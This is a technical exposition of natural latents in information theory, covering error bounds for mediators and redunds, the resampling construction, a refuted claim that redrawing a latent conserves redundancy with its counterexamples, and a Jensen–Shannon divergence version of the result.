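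By September 2025 they had rebuilt the paper on deterministic latents, which need no third assumption and allow the stronger conclusion that one latent is nearly a function of the other. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* had already argued for using them, citing shorter proofs and better bounds, but acknowledged that this gives up the resampling construction. Requiring determinism also excludes latents such as an exact real-valued bias. Lorell's theorem of August 2026 limits that loss for two finite observables.

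Each deterministic redundancy error exceeds its stochastic counterpart by H(Λ′|X,Y), so the central inequality is the stochastic bound plus 2·H(Λ′|X,Y). A June 2024 addendum to *Natural Latents: The Math* uses this connection. If two stochastic natural latents are both nearly functions of the observables, they contain little private noise, so each nearly determines the other.

### More observables and more conditions

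Under weak redundancy, the stated bounds get worse as the number of observables, n, grows. Wentworth and Lorell call their bound in *Natural Latents: The Math* "somewhat unimpressive, since it scales with the system size".

The growth comes from two rules for combining diagrams. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* (johnswentworth and Lorell, 2023) had proved both shortly before (johnswentworth is Wentworth's username). The Stitching Rule joins two diagrams along the variables they share, if those variables separate the rest. The joined diagram's error is the sum of the two diagrams' errors and the error in the separation. The Frankenstein Rule takes several diagrams with a common ordering of the variables and builds a new one, choosing each variable's incoming arrows from any of them. The new diagram's error is at most the sum of all their errors.

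The proof of the stochastic theorem combines the mediation diagram (error ε₁) with the redundancy diagram for one observable (ε₂), using the independence of the latents given the observables (ε₃). The errors add up to ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃. Repeating this for each of the n observables and combining the results gives a total error of n(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃). For two observables, this is the 2(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃) in the March 2025 version. The general total counts the same mediation error n times. A finer form of the Frankenstein Rule avoids some of this repeated counting by including, for each variable, only the error from the diagram that supplies its arrows.

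Grouping the observables into two halves, as Wentworth and Lorell propose, does not always improve the bound. They expect much better bounds for 1,000 rolls of a die treated as two batches of 500, but when the latent is the die's bias, batching raises the bound from about 3.6 bits to about 5. Mediation is exact, so only the redundancy errors contribute. Leaving out one roll in 1,000 loses about 0.0036 bits about the bias, and 1,000 such errors add up to 3.6 bits. With two batches, each redundancy error is about 2.5 bits, which gives a total of 5 bits.

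Grouping observables helps when mediation is imperfect. A mediation error of 0.01 bits over 1,000 observables contributes 10 bits to the first bound. Merging observables never increases the mediation error, so merging them into two halves reduces the contribution to at most 0.02 bits.

Under strong redundancy, where each observable alone nearly determines Λ′, the error bound does not depend on n. We can apply the central inequality to any two observables, and their mediation error is no larger than that of the full set, so the bound is ε_med + 2ε_red.

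### When a bound is small enough to matter

H(Λ′|Λ) cannot exceed H(Λ′), so an upper bound on it is useful only if it is well below H(Λ′). For natural latents, the errors can be compared with the mutual information I(X;Y) instead. If we take the constant latent as the mediator, the central inequality becomes H(Λ′) ≤ I(X;Y) + H(Λ′|X) + H(Λ′|Y), so a redund's entropy cannot be much more than I(X;Y). Any latent Λ also satisfies I(X;Y) ≤ H(Λ) + I(X;Y|Λ), so a good mediator's entropy cannot be much less than I(X;Y). The entropy of a deterministic natural latent therefore equals I(X;Y) to within the latent's errors, and errors that are small relative to one are small relative to the other.

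Several earlier examples, in bits, show how much the inequality can tell us:

| Mediator Λ | Redund Λ′ | Bound on H(Λ′ given Λ) | True value | H(Λ′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y, binary source at q = 0.001 | X | 0.011 | 0.011 | 1 |
| Bias of a coin | Median of 1,000 tosses | 0.058 | 0.041 | 1 |
| Label of one of 32 coins | First bit of the label | 0.18 | 0 | 1 |
| Label of one of 32 coins | Redrawn label | 3.4 | 1.7 | 5 |
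| Constant, binary source at q = 0.11 | X | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, both latents have a total error of 0.5 bits, yet one contains a full bit and the other contains nothing, so near-uniqueness doesn't usefully constrain the latent at that level of error. Even an error of 0.01 bits can be too large if the latent has little entropy. Two latents with every error at 0.01 bits agree to within 0.03 bits, which is 3% of a one-bit latent but more than the total entropy of a 0.02-bit latent.

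All these guarantees concern average code length, but a user may care more about how often a guess is right. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* says in a footnote that low conditional entropy "may or may not" imply that some function of X equals the latent with high probability. For discrete variables, it does. If the most likely value of a variable has probability p, the entropy is at least 2(1−p) bits. Averaging over X, the best guess of Λ from X is wrong with probability at most H(Λ|X)/2. In the example where Λ is the median of the first batch, 0.058 bits of entropy remain once the second batch is known, so the best guess from the second batch is wrong at most 2.9% of the time. The actual rate is about 1.8%.

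The reverse implication fails, because a guess can be right almost every time and still leave a large conditional entropy. Even for a single bit, a guess that is wrong 1% of the time can leave 0.08 bits of entropy, and the remaining entropy has no upper limit as the number of possible values grows. Let Y be a fair bit, and let X be the same bit followed, one time in a thousand, by a string of 10,000 random bits. Let Λ = X. Someone who sees only Y can guess that there is no string and be right 99.9% of the time, but H(Λ|Y) is about 10 bits, nearly all of it from the rare strings. Two agents could compare their values for such a latent in hundreds of cases and agree every time, even though the latent is far from meeting the redundancy condition.

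## Can a natural latent be constructed from the distribution alone?

The inequalities for mediators and redunds compare latents that someone has already found. In the examples so far, we could guess a good candidate because we knew the data came from a numbered coin or a hidden bit. With only the table of probabilities P[x,y], we can still check a candidate easily by computing three mutual informations. Finding one is much harder, because we have to choose a distribution over the latent's values for every cell of the table. By Csirmaz's bound, Λ needs at most |X||Y| + 3 values, which leaves 24 free numbers to choose for the binary source and about 1.6 billion for the 32 coins, with 201 possible counts per batch.

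The total error is also not convex in those numbers, so a downhill search can get stuck. On the binary source at q = 0.11, the hidden bit W and its complement each have a total error of 0.36 bits. The latent halfway between them is pure noise and has a total error of 0.50 bits.

### The universal natural latent conjecture

At the end of *Natural Latents: The Math*, Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that, for any distribution over X₁, …, Xₙ with an approximate natural latent, one can be constructed by redrawing all the observables at once, each from its conditional distribution given all the others. The redrawn set might not be the best approximate natural latent, and they left open how good the approximation would be.

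They also conjectured a test for whether a natural latent exists. The test treats the redrawn values as the data and the original values as a latent over them. Mediation then holds exactly, because the redrawn values are independent given the originals. If the conjecture is right, a natural latent exists over the original observables if and only if this reversed latent also satisfies redundancy.

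For two observables and zero error, both conjectures follow from the component label J. If an exact natural latent exists, X and Y are independent given J, so redrawing X given Y gives a fresh draw from P[X|J]. The redrawn pair (X′,Y′) is then J plus noise. Conversely, if (X,Y) is an exact redund over (X′,Y′), then (X,Y) can depend on (X′,Y′) only through J, so X′ and Y are independent given J. Since (X′,Y) has the same distribution as (X,Y), X and Y are also independent given J.

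A commenter on the post proposed a counterexample with 100 numbers of up to a million, rerolled until their sum leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by a million. Given any 99 of the numbers, the last has only two possible values, so the redrawn set almost repeats the data. The reply was that probably no natural latent exists in this case, and the conjecture applies only if one does. A simpler example of the same kind shows a limit on how good the approximation can be.

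### Redrawing every observable at once

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* develops the recipe. Write X₋ᵢ for all the observables except Xᵢ. For each i, we compute the conditional distribution P[Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ] and draw a value X′ᵢ from it, using separate randomness for each i. The latent is the whole redrawn set R = (X′₁, …, X′ₙ), and its defining distribution is

P[R = (x′₁, …, x′ₙ) | x₁, …, xₙ] = ∏ᵢ P[Xᵢ = x′ᵢ | x₋ᵢ].

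The post's example has three batches of 500 rolls of one biased die. To redraw the first batch, we sample a bias from its posterior distribution given the 1,000 rolls in the other two, then simulate 500 new rolls with that bias. We do the same for the second and third batches, sampling a new bias each time. The 1,500 simulated rolls are the latent.

Intuitively, each observable contains the natural latent plus some noise of its own. Redrawing an observable preserves the natural latent, because the other observables determine it, but replaces the noise, because they contain no information about it.

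We can work this out by hand for the earlier table with two blocks. In the upper block, redrawing X gives x₁ with probability 2/3 and x₂ with probability 1/3, whichever column we start from. Redrawing Y gives y₁ or y₂ with equal probability. The lower block works the same way with its own probabilities. R therefore reveals the block and nothing else about the data, and all its stochastic errors are zero. Its entropy is 2.85 bits, of which 0.97 come from the block label and 1.88 are noise from redrawing. Merging all values of R that lead to the same posterior distribution over the data removes the noise and leaves just the label. In approximate cases this rarely helps, because nearly every value of R leads to a slightly different posterior.

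### Competitive optimality

When no exact natural latent exists, there is usually no single best approximate one, because reducing one error can increase another. The 2024 post therefore uses a weaker standard, competitive optimality, which requires a constructed latent's errors to be at most a fixed multiple of those of any other latent over the same observables. If the constructed latent R meets this standard but still has large errors, every other latent must have errors at least a fixed fraction as large.

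The theorem assumes strong redundancy and at least three observables. Let Λ be any latent with a mediation error of at most ε_med and a strong redundancy error of at most ε_red for each observable. For three observables, R then has a strong redundancy error of at most

9ε_med + 7ε_red.

For R, the redundancy error also limits the mediation error. The reason is that X′ᵢ has the same relationship to X₋ᵢ as Xᵢ does, so H(X₋ᵢ|Xᵢ) = H(X₋ᵢ|X′ᵢ), which is at least H(X₋ᵢ|R) because X′ᵢ is part of R. Hence

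I(R;X₋ᵢ|Xᵢ) = H(X₋ᵢ|Xᵢ) − H(X₋ᵢ|Xᵢ,R) ≥ H(X₋ᵢ|R) − H(X₋ᵢ|Xᵢ,R) = I(Xᵢ;X₋ᵢ|R).

So the error in treating each observable as independent of the rest given R is no larger than the error in using that observable in place of all of them. By the joint independence rule of johnswentworth and Lorell, the error in treating all n observables as independent at once given R is at most the sum of the individual independence errors.

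We still need to bound the redundancy error, which takes four steps. The post gives them as diagrams, but they are easy to follow as inequalities.

The first step shows that any one observable nearly separates the other two:

I(X₂;X₃|X₁) ≤ I(X₂;Λ|X₁) + I(X₂;X₃|Λ,X₁) ≤ ε_red + ε_med.

The second step shows that R is weakly redundant. If we leave out X₂, we lose no information about X′₂, because we drew X′₂ without using X₂. We drew X′₁ from X₂ and X₃, but by the first step X₃ alone predicts it nearly as well. Likewise, X₁ alone predicts X′₃ nearly as well as X₁ and X₂ together. The total loss about R is therefore at most 2(ε_med + ε_red).

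The third step uses the stochastic theorem for a mediator and a weak redund, with R as the redund, to show that Λ nearly mediates between the data and R. The theorem's third assumption holds exactly, because we draw R from the observables without using Λ. For three observables, the error is at most 3(ε_med + 2(ε_med + ε_red)) = 9ε_med + 6ε_red.

In the last step, we replace the full data with a single observable. That observable gives nearly all the available information about Λ, and Λ gives nearly all the information about R, so the replacement adds only one more ε_red.

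One of the diagram rules behind the original proof was wrong as first stated. johnswentworth and Lorell had allowed any reordering of a group of variables that are all joined to one another, but they restricted the rule after a counterexample appeared in the comments. The rule still holds when no arrows enter the group from outside. The third step of the resampling proof uses only this case, and the same bounds also follow from the chain rule without diagrams.

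### How the bound grows with the number of observables

If we repeat the four steps with n observables, the bound becomes n²ε_med + (n² − n + 1)ε_red. We can do better by bounding the contribution of each redrawn observable separately. Let δ = ε_med + ε_red. The first step holds for groups of observables as well as single ones, so any one group separates two others to within δ. The redrawn observables are independent given the data, so

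I(R;X₋ᵢ|Xᵢ) ≤ Σₖ I(X′ₖ;X₋ᵢ|Xᵢ).

When k differs from i, the term is at most δ by the first step. For X′ᵢ itself, we split the other observables into two groups A and B and find

I(X′ᵢ;A,B|Xᵢ) ≤ I(A;B|Xᵢ) + I(Xᵢ;A|B) + I(Xᵢ;B|A) ≤ 3δ.

The total is at most (n + 2)(ε_med + ε_red). For three observables the constants 9 and 7 both fall to 5.

The error bound for R must grow with n. Suppose n bits are uniformly random except that the number of ones is always even. The constant latent has a mediation error of 1 bit and no redundancy error. Each bit is determined by the others, so redrawing it changes nothing and R is a copy of the data. Given one bit, n − 2 bits of R are still unknown. With 24 bits, R's error is 22 bits, more than twice the 9-bit bound that the three-observable formula would give. If an even number of ones is only slightly more likely than an odd number, the constant latent's error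 is tiny, but R's error is still roughly n times as large.

### A normal distribution with 24 measurements

As a check, the 2024 post computes R for a normal distribution with a known latent. The latent θ is standard normal, and there are 24 noisy measurements Xᵢ = θ + 0.5Zᵢ, with independent standard normal noises Zᵢ. The calculation uses only the covariances of the measurements. The errors below are in bits, and each redundancy error is for one observable.

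| Error | θ | Redrawn set R |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 | 0.001 |
| Strong redundancy | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Weak redundancy | 0.0304 | 0.0301 |

The errors for θ can be calculated from its precision, the reciprocal of its variance. The prior on θ has precision 1 and each measurement adds 4, so the precision is 5 after one measurement, 93 after 23 and 97 after all 24. The strong redundancy error is ½ log(97/5) ≈ 2.139 bits and the weak one is ½ log(97/93) ≈ 0.030 bits.

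R matches θ closely, and its redundancy errors are slightly lower. But under strong redundancy neither is a very good latent, because a single measurement provides only about 1.16 bits about θ and misses 2.14 bits. As with longer batches of coin tosses, more precise measurements would not reduce the error in bits, which rises towards ½ log 24 ≈ 2.29 as the noise shrinks.

From the error of R, the post concludes that no latent for this system has 9ε_med + 7ε_red below 2.13 bits. As the example with an even number of ones shows, those constants do not hold for 24 observables in general. The conclusion is still correct here, and the first step of the proof gives a stronger one. Set aside one measurement and split the other 23 into a group A of 11 and a group B of 12. Every latent then satisfies

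ε_med + ε_red ≥ I(A;B|X₁) = ½ log( (49 × 53) / (5 × 97) ) ≈ 1.21 bits.

The 2.14 bits of θ are therefore less than twice the minimum.

### Why the theorem fails for two observables

The proof needs a third observable. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* says that a proof for two observables is probably possible and would likely improve the constants.

The recipe does tolerably well on the binary source at q = 0.11. Redrawing each bit from the other gives a mediation error of 0.10 bits and redundancy errors of 0.21 bits each. The errors total 0.52 bits, slightly more than the constant latent's 0.50 and about one and a half times the hidden bit W's 0.36.

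Other pairs do far worse. Let A and B be independent random strings of 1,000 bits. Y contains both strings, and X is a copy of A with probability 0.99 and of B with probability 0.01. The copy latent Λ = X mediates exactly, and its only error is the h(0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits of uncertainty about which string X copied.

Now redraw X from Y. We choose between the two strings again, with the same probabilities, and about 2% of the time this choice differs from the original one. X′ is then a string that someone holding X has never seen, so it carries 1,000 bits about Y that X lacks. On average, the redundancy error is

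I(X′,Y′;Y|X) = H(X′|X) − H(X′|Y) ≈ 19.9 bits,

about 250 times the total error of the copy latent. Longer strings raise it without limit, while the copy latent's error stays at 0.08 bits. So for two observables R is not competitively optimal, and any valid bound on its errors has to depend on how many values the observables can take.

The same example rules out a proportional bound under weak redundancy for any number of observables. Adding a third observable that is always 0 changes none of the errors above, because leaving it out loses no information. This does not work under strong redundancy, where the added observable would have to reveal the latent by itself, which a constant cannot do. The conjecture without strong redundancy was still an open question in a later comment on *Natural Latents: The Math*.

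In this example, X′ is the copy latent redrawn from Y alone. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, from August 2025, claimed to prove that redrawing any latent from one observable keeps its redundancy errors within a constant factor, but a counterexample in the comments refuted the claim. The 2024 theorem does not use that claim, so it still holds for three or more observables.

### What the construction is useful for

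Even when its stochastic errors are small, R is an unwieldy latent. For the three batches of die rolls, it uses 1,500 simulated rolls to convey a bias with five free parameters. It is also far from a function of the data. The simulated rolls can contain nearly 3,900 bits of randomness, all of which counts towards the deterministic redundancy errors.

Computing R requires the conditional distribution of each observable given all the others. For normal variables, these distributions follow from the covariance matrix, but a general joint probability table for n observables with k values each has kⁿ cells.

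In a reply to a comment on the 2024 post, its author expected most people to find a candidate latent by some other method and then check the conditions directly. Resampling would mainly help those who need to show that no better latent exists, for example when designing a toy environment whose natural latents are known in advance. The author had previously thought this was the central use case, but now called it a "somewhat atypical use case".

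## Does redrawing a latent from one observable keep its errors small?

The copy latent from the previous section had a total error of 0.08 bits, but redrawing it from Y gave a latent with a redundancy error of 19.9 bits. For nearly two months in 2025, Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that this could not happen.

The operation itself is simple. Given the value of Y, draw a new latent Λ′ from the conditional distribution P[Λ|Y], ignoring both X and the original value of Λ:

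P[x, y, Λ′ = λ] = P[x, y] · P[Λ = λ | Y = y].

Because Λ′ is drawn using only Y, I(Λ′;X|Y) is zero, whatever it was for Λ. One redundancy condition therefore holds exactly, which makes later algebra much easier. We still need to know how much the other redundancy error, I(Λ′;Y|X), can grow.

Redrawing a latent from one observable often barely increases its total error. Suppose a coin's bias can have any value between 0 and 1, and X and Y are two long batches of tosses. As a latent, the bias has redundancy errors of about 0.5 bits each and no mediation error. Let Λ′ be the bias redrawn from Y. Given Y, Λ′ has some variance v. Given only X, its variance is 3v, because the steps from X to the bias, from the bias to Y, and from Y to Λ′ each add v independently. The redundancy error is then ½ log 3 ≈ 0.79 bits for X and zero for Y, so the total redundancy error falls from 1 bit to 0.79. The mediation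 error rises from zero to ½ log 1.5 ≈ 0.29 bits, which leaves the overall total nearly unchanged.

The KL divergence from the old joint distribution to the new one is I(Λ;X|Y), which is small by assumption. This is another reason to expect the errors to stay small, since distributions this close should have nearly the same properties.

### The ninefold claim

The post *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* claimed that I(Λ′;Y|X) is at most 9ε if both redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε and every combination of values of X, Y and Λ has positive probability. Its proof had three steps.

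It is enough to prove the claim for arbitrarily small errors. Let Γ equal Λ with probability z, and otherwise equal a constant symbol that Λ never takes. The constant carries no information about the data, so each redundancy error of Γ is exactly z times that of Λ. The same holds after redrawing. So if Λ violates the claim, Γ does too, and we can make its errors as small as we like by shrinking z.

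*Replacing KL divergence by Hellinger distance.* The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions is

d²(P,Q) = Σ (√P[x] − √Q[x])².

When P and Q are nearly equal, a Taylor expansion gives D(P‖Q) ≈ 2d²(P,Q), with D in nats. The post argued that this approximation becomes exact as the errors shrink. D is never smaller than d², so when D is small, the square roots of the probabilities are close together.

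The Hellinger distance d is an ordinary straight-line distance between vectors of square roots of probabilities, so it obeys the triangle inequality. We can therefore bound the distance from P[Λ|Y] to P[Λ′|X] by going through P[Λ|X,Y] and then P[Λ|X], and adding the lengths of the three steps. The two redundancy conditions bound the root-mean-square lengths of the first two steps by √(ε/2) each. The last step is no longer than the first, because averaging both distributions over Y cannot increase the squared distance. The total is at most 3√(ε/2), and twice the square of this bound is 9ε.

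Numerical searches seemed consistent with this. In the worst cases the optimiser found, the redrawn error was about four times the sum of the two original errors. One original error was five to ten times the other in these cases, so the redrawn error was less than five times the larger original error. According to the post, it might be possible to remove one leg of the path and lower the factor from nine to four.

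In mid-October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood reported in the comments on the August post that the approximation step was wrong. They gave a counterexample in which the redrawn error was more than ten times the larger of the original errors. According to *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they had spent about 20 hours on the proof before finding the flaw. The text of the post still contains the ninefold theorem. The correction appears only in the comments, so copies stored before mid-October don't include it. A larger proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* relied on the theorem, so it failed too.

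### Why small errors were not enough

For the Taylor expansion to work, the ratio P[x]/Q[x] must be close to 1, and scaling down does not bring it any closer. It multiplies both probabilities by z and leaves their ratio unchanged. Gillen and Harwood illustrated this with two distributions on a single bit:

P(0) = zp, P(1) = 1 − zp, and Q(0) = zq, Q(1) = 1 − zq.

As z goes to zero, P and Q both put nearly all their probability on 1, so they become almost identical. But in nats,

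D(P‖Q) ≈ z (p ln(p/q) − p + q) and 2d²(P,Q) ≈ 2z (√p − √q)².

Both are proportional to z, so z cancels from their ratio. The limit depends only on p/q:

| p/q | Limit of D / 2d² |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.58 |
| 1/4 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 2.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.42 |

The limit has no upper bound, since it grows like ½ ln(p/q).

In the thread, johnswentworth at first doubted that this was fatal. The third-order term of the expansion has a factor of P[x], so it goes to zero with z. But the second-order term goes to zero at the same rate, so the third-order term never becomes negligible relative to it. After checking the code and the algebra, he and Lorell agreed that the approximation requires probability ratios near 1, and estimated a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

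For the latents in the proof, the constant symbol has the same probability, 1 − z, in both of the distributions we compare, so it contributes nothing to either measure. Scaling therefore multiplies both D and d² by exactly z, which leaves their ratio unchanged. If the scaling and approximation steps were both right, they would prove that D equals 2d² for the original latent, whatever its errors. But d² is never more than 2 and D has no upper limit, so at least one of those steps is wrong.

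Information theorists already knew about this problem. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, use the same kind of pair, with one outcome of vanishing probability, to find the largest possible ratio between two measures of divergence. They also prove that KL divergence approaches a fixed multiple of other smooth measures if the largest value of P[x]/Q[x] tends to 1. Sason (2026), in *Relative Entropy under Ordered Chi-Squared Constraints*, also warns that second-order approximations can fail when the probabilities in Q approach zero.

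Bounding the ratio is not enough either. A lemma in *Conditional Fisher-Information Central Limit Theorems under Log-Concavity with Information-Theoretic Consequences* (2026) gives conditions under which D approaches 2d². The example above meets one of them, a bounded ratio, but fails another, which requires that the two distributions not differ to leading order on outcomes whose probability vanishes in the limit. In the example, they differ to leading order only on such an outcome.

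### A counterexample with three bits

The proof is flawed, and its conclusion is also false. The following table gives a counterexample in which X, Y and Λ are bits and m is a small number.

| | Λ = 0 | Λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0, Y = 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| X = 1, Y = 0 | m | 0 |
| X = 1, Y = 1 | 1/2 − m | 0 |

If X is 0, Λ is a fair coin toss, and if X is 1, Λ is always 0. Once X is known, Y gives no further information about Λ, so I(Λ;Y|X) = 0. Y alone predicts Λ almost as well as X does. The prediction is wrong only in the rare case in the middle row, where we would predict a fair toss from Y but Λ is certain to be 0. That error loses one bit and happens with probability m, so I(Λ;X|Y) ≈ m bits.

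Now redraw Λ from Y. In the rare case, Λ′ is a fair toss, so half the time it is 1. Someone who knows only that X is 1 would give that outcome a probability of about m, so it carries about log(1/m) bits of surprise. The redrawn error is

I(Λ′;Y|X) ≈ m (½ log(1/m) − 0.28) bits.

The ratio of the redrawn latent's error to the original error, m, grows without limit as m shrinks. It is about 4.7 at m = 0.001, passes 9 at about m = 0.0000026, and reaches about 9.7 at m = 0.000001. The zeros in the table violate the theorem's assumption that every combination has positive probability, but we can replace them with positive numbers small enough to change the errors as little as we like.

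This slow growth also explains why the numerical search missed the problem. The largest ratio in the August plot was about 4, at a combined error of 0.005 nats, where this table gives about 3.3. Ratios above nine appear in this family only at errors thousands of times smaller, where rounding makes ordinary computer arithmetic unreliable. Gillen and Harwood mistook their first counterexamples for rounding errors, and confirmed them only with arbitrary-precision software.

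The thread also has a family of examples that keeps every cell positive, with parameters a, b, c, d and r. Its eight probabilities are a, a, b, rb, c, c, c and d, where d is whatever remains. If b = 10c and c goes to zero, the ratio of the redrawn error to the sum of the original two tends to

5(r + 1)/11,

which we can make as large as we like by increasing r. The following arrangement of the eight probabilities reproduces that limit.

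| | Λ = 0 | Λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0, Y = 0 | a | a |
| X = 0, Y = 1 | c | c |
| X = 1, Y = 0 | rb | b |
| X = 1, Y = 1 | d | c |

It works like the three-row table, with rb in the role of m. The ratio approaches its limit extremely slowly, because the convergence depends on the logarithm of c. One set of values in the thread is a = 0.25, b = 10⁻⁹⁰, c = 10⁻⁹¹ and r = 20 million. The limit for that r is about nine million, but these values give a ratio of only about 137.

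Λ is a poor mediator in the three-bit table, but requiring good mediation as well would not guarantee small errors after redrawing. In the last section's example of two random strings, the copy latent mediates exactly, yet redrawing it still causes the large redundancy error and raises the mediation error from zero to the same 19.9 bits.

### What remains true for KL divergence

The scaling step was correct, and so was the Hellinger geometry. Without the false approximation, they still give a bound that depends on how rare the rare cases are. *Information Recovery from Pairwise Measurements* (2015) proves that D is at most (2 + ln K)·d² if P[x]/Q[x] never exceeds K. In our case, P is P[Λ|Y] and Q is P[Λ′|X]. Since Λ′ comes from Y,

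P[Λ′ = λ | x] ≥ P[y|x] · P[λ|y],

so the ratio of P[λ|y] to P[Λ′=λ|x] is at most 1/P[y|x]. Using d² ≤ D for each leg of the triangle argument, we get

I(Λ′;Y|X) ≤ 9 (2 + ln(1/π)) ε,

where π is the smallest positive value of P[y|x]. If no such probability is below 1%, the factor is about 59. It is larger than nine, but it depends only on the observables, so it holds for every latent over them. The three-bit table shows that some logarithmic dependence on π is unavoidable.

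Wentworth and Lorell looked for a repair without such a factor. They found an inequality about applying two factorisations in a row, with a proof that they worked out in conversation with a language model. Define three distributions that share the true P[X,Y] but predict the latent in different ways (R here is a distribution, not the redrawn set of the last section):

- Q = P[X,Y] · P[Λ|X], which predicts Λ from X alone
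- S = P[X,Y] · P[Λ|Y], which predicts Λ from Y alone and is also the joint distribution of the data and Λ′
- R = P[X,Y] · P[Λ′|X], which predicts the redrawn latent from X alone.

Then D(P‖Q) = I(Λ;Y|X) and D(P‖S) = I(Λ;X|Y), and the inequality is

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

The proof uses the log-sum inequality, which says that Σ aᵢ log(aᵢ/bᵢ) is at least (Σ aᵢ) log(Σ aᵢ / Σ bᵢ) for nonnegative numbers. Fix x and λ, and for each y let a = P[y|x]P[λ|x,y] and b = P[y|x]P[λ|y]. Summing over y gives P[λ|x] for the a terms and P[Λ′=λ|x] for the b terms. Averaging over x and summing over λ turns the log-sum inequality into

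D(P‖S) ≥ D(Q‖R).

Finally, we split log(P/R) into log(P/Q) + log(Q/R). The second term depends only on X and Λ, which have the same joint distribution under P and Q, so D(P‖R) = D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖R). Combining the two results proves the inequality.

This inequality bounds D(P‖R), which averages the surprise under P, but the error of Λ′ is D(S‖R), which averages it under S. The inequality therefore doesn't establish the original claim, although it looks very close to it, with a factor of one instead of nine. In the three-bit table, nearly all of the error of Λ′ comes from the outcome Λ = 1 when X = 1 and Y = 0. This outcome has probability m/2 under S but never happens under P, so D(P‖R) is only about 0.72m. A commenter on a later post by Lorell gave the same diagnosis, that a bound on an average under P barely constrains values that are rare under P but common under the redrawn distribution.

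Wentworth and Lorell also conjectured that chaining works for any two diagrams, up to a constant factor. Lorell found numerical counterexamples to the most general version. The version that combines one redundancy condition with mediation survived their tests, and the argument above proves it too. Redraw Λ from Y, and let M′ be the factorisation P[Λ]P[Y|Λ]S[X|Λ] that treats X and Y as independent given the redrawn latent. Splitting the logarithm as before gives

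D(P‖M′) = I(X;Y|Λ) + E D( P[X|Λ] ‖ S[X|Λ] ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y).

The last step holds because ignoring Y cannot increase a divergence. The average is again under P, so this does not bound the mediation error of Λ′.

### A theorem for Jensen–Shannon divergence

Wentworth and Lorell had listed what a proof by triangle inequality would need. They wanted a true distance between distributions that redrawing never increases, and that equals the KL error at P. In October 2025, Lorell gave up the last requirement and proved the result for a different error measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

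JS(U‖V) = ½ D(U ‖ (U+V)/2) + ½ D(V ‖ (U+V)/2).

If a fair coin toss decides whether a sample is drawn from U or V, JS(U‖V) is the number of bits the sample reveals about the toss, so the divergence can never exceed 1 bit. *Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2023) notes that it is always defined, while KL(U‖V) is infinite if V gives zero probability to something that can happen under U. The divergence itself is not strictly a distance, but *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves that its square root is.

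Write j_X for JS(P‖Q), the error in predicting Λ from X alone, and j_Y for JS(P‖S), the error in predicting it from Y alone. Let j_med be the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P and the mediation factorisation P[Λ]P[X|Λ]P[Y|Λ]. For a latent redrawn from Y, the theorem of Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, gives these bounds:

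| Error of Λ′ | Bound |
|---|---|
| Predicting Λ′ from Y alone | 0 |
| Predicting Λ′ from X alone | (2√j_Y + √j_X)² |
| Mediation | (2√j_Y + √j_med)² |

If all three original errors equal j, both nonzero bounds are 9j, the same factor of nine as before. More loosely, no error of Λ′ exceeds 5(j_X + j_Y + j_med).

The proof uses the same steps as the August proof. The error in predicting Λ′ from X alone is JS(S‖R), so we bound the distance from S to R by going through P and Q. The distance from S to P is √j_Y, and from P to Q it is √j_X. The distance from Q to R is at most √j_Y, because averaging P and S over Y gives Q and R, and averaging does not increase the divergence. For mediation, we go from S to P, then to the mediation factorisation of P, then to that of S. These distances are √j_Y, √j_med and at most √j_Y.

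Lorell also tested the bounds on three binary variables by random sampling and gradient ascent, and found no violations. The August claim had passed similar tests, so the proof is much better evidence than the tests.

The Hellinger distance d would work equally well. It is also a true distance that averaging does not increase, so the same path gives the same three bounds for d². An inequality that Sason and Verdú extend to general distributions implies that JS, in bits, is always between 0.5 and about 0.72 times d². The two versions of the theorem therefore differ only in their constants.

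### What a different error measure gains and loses

The counterexamples show how differently rare events affect the two measures. The table gives the only nonzero redundancy error, in bits, before and after redrawing from Y.

| Example | KL before | KL after | JS before | JS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bits, m = 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0047 | 0.00031 | 0.00056 |
| Three bits, m = 0.000001 | 0.0000010 | 0.0000097 | 0.00000031 | 0.00000056 |
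| Two strings of 1,000 bits | 0.08 | 19.9 | 0.015 | 0.024 |

In the three-bit example, the Jensen–Shannon error grows by a factor of about 1.8 however small m is. The last row shows the drawback of this stability. When the redrawn latent is the string that X did not copy, KL divergence includes all 1,000 unfamiliar bits, but Jensen–Shannon divergence reflects little more than the fact that something unexpected happened, so it makes the redrawn latent look nearly redundant.

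The earlier guarantees also depend on KL errors being conditional mutual informations. A small Jensen–Shannon error cannot replace the KL error in the proof that a mediator determines a redund, because it does not limit how many bits are missing in rare cases.

Sason explains that the KL divergence D(P‖Q) is also the expected extra length of a message when the data follow P but the code was designed for Q. One commenter on Lorell's post argued that KL's asymmetry is therefore desirable, since one distribution is true and the other is a model of it. Another defended KL for natural latents because minds that have to compress and predict their surroundings should prefer models that add little extra length. Lorell considered Jensen–Shannon divergence somewhat ad hoc by comparison and was unsure whether to adopt it throughout.

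Jensen–Shannon divergence is never more than half the KL divergence, so if all the KL errors of Λ are at most ε, the Jensen–Shannon errors of Λ′ are at most 4.5ε. Converting a Jensen–Shannon bound back into a KL bound requires a bound on the probability ratios, like the one with ln(1/π) above.

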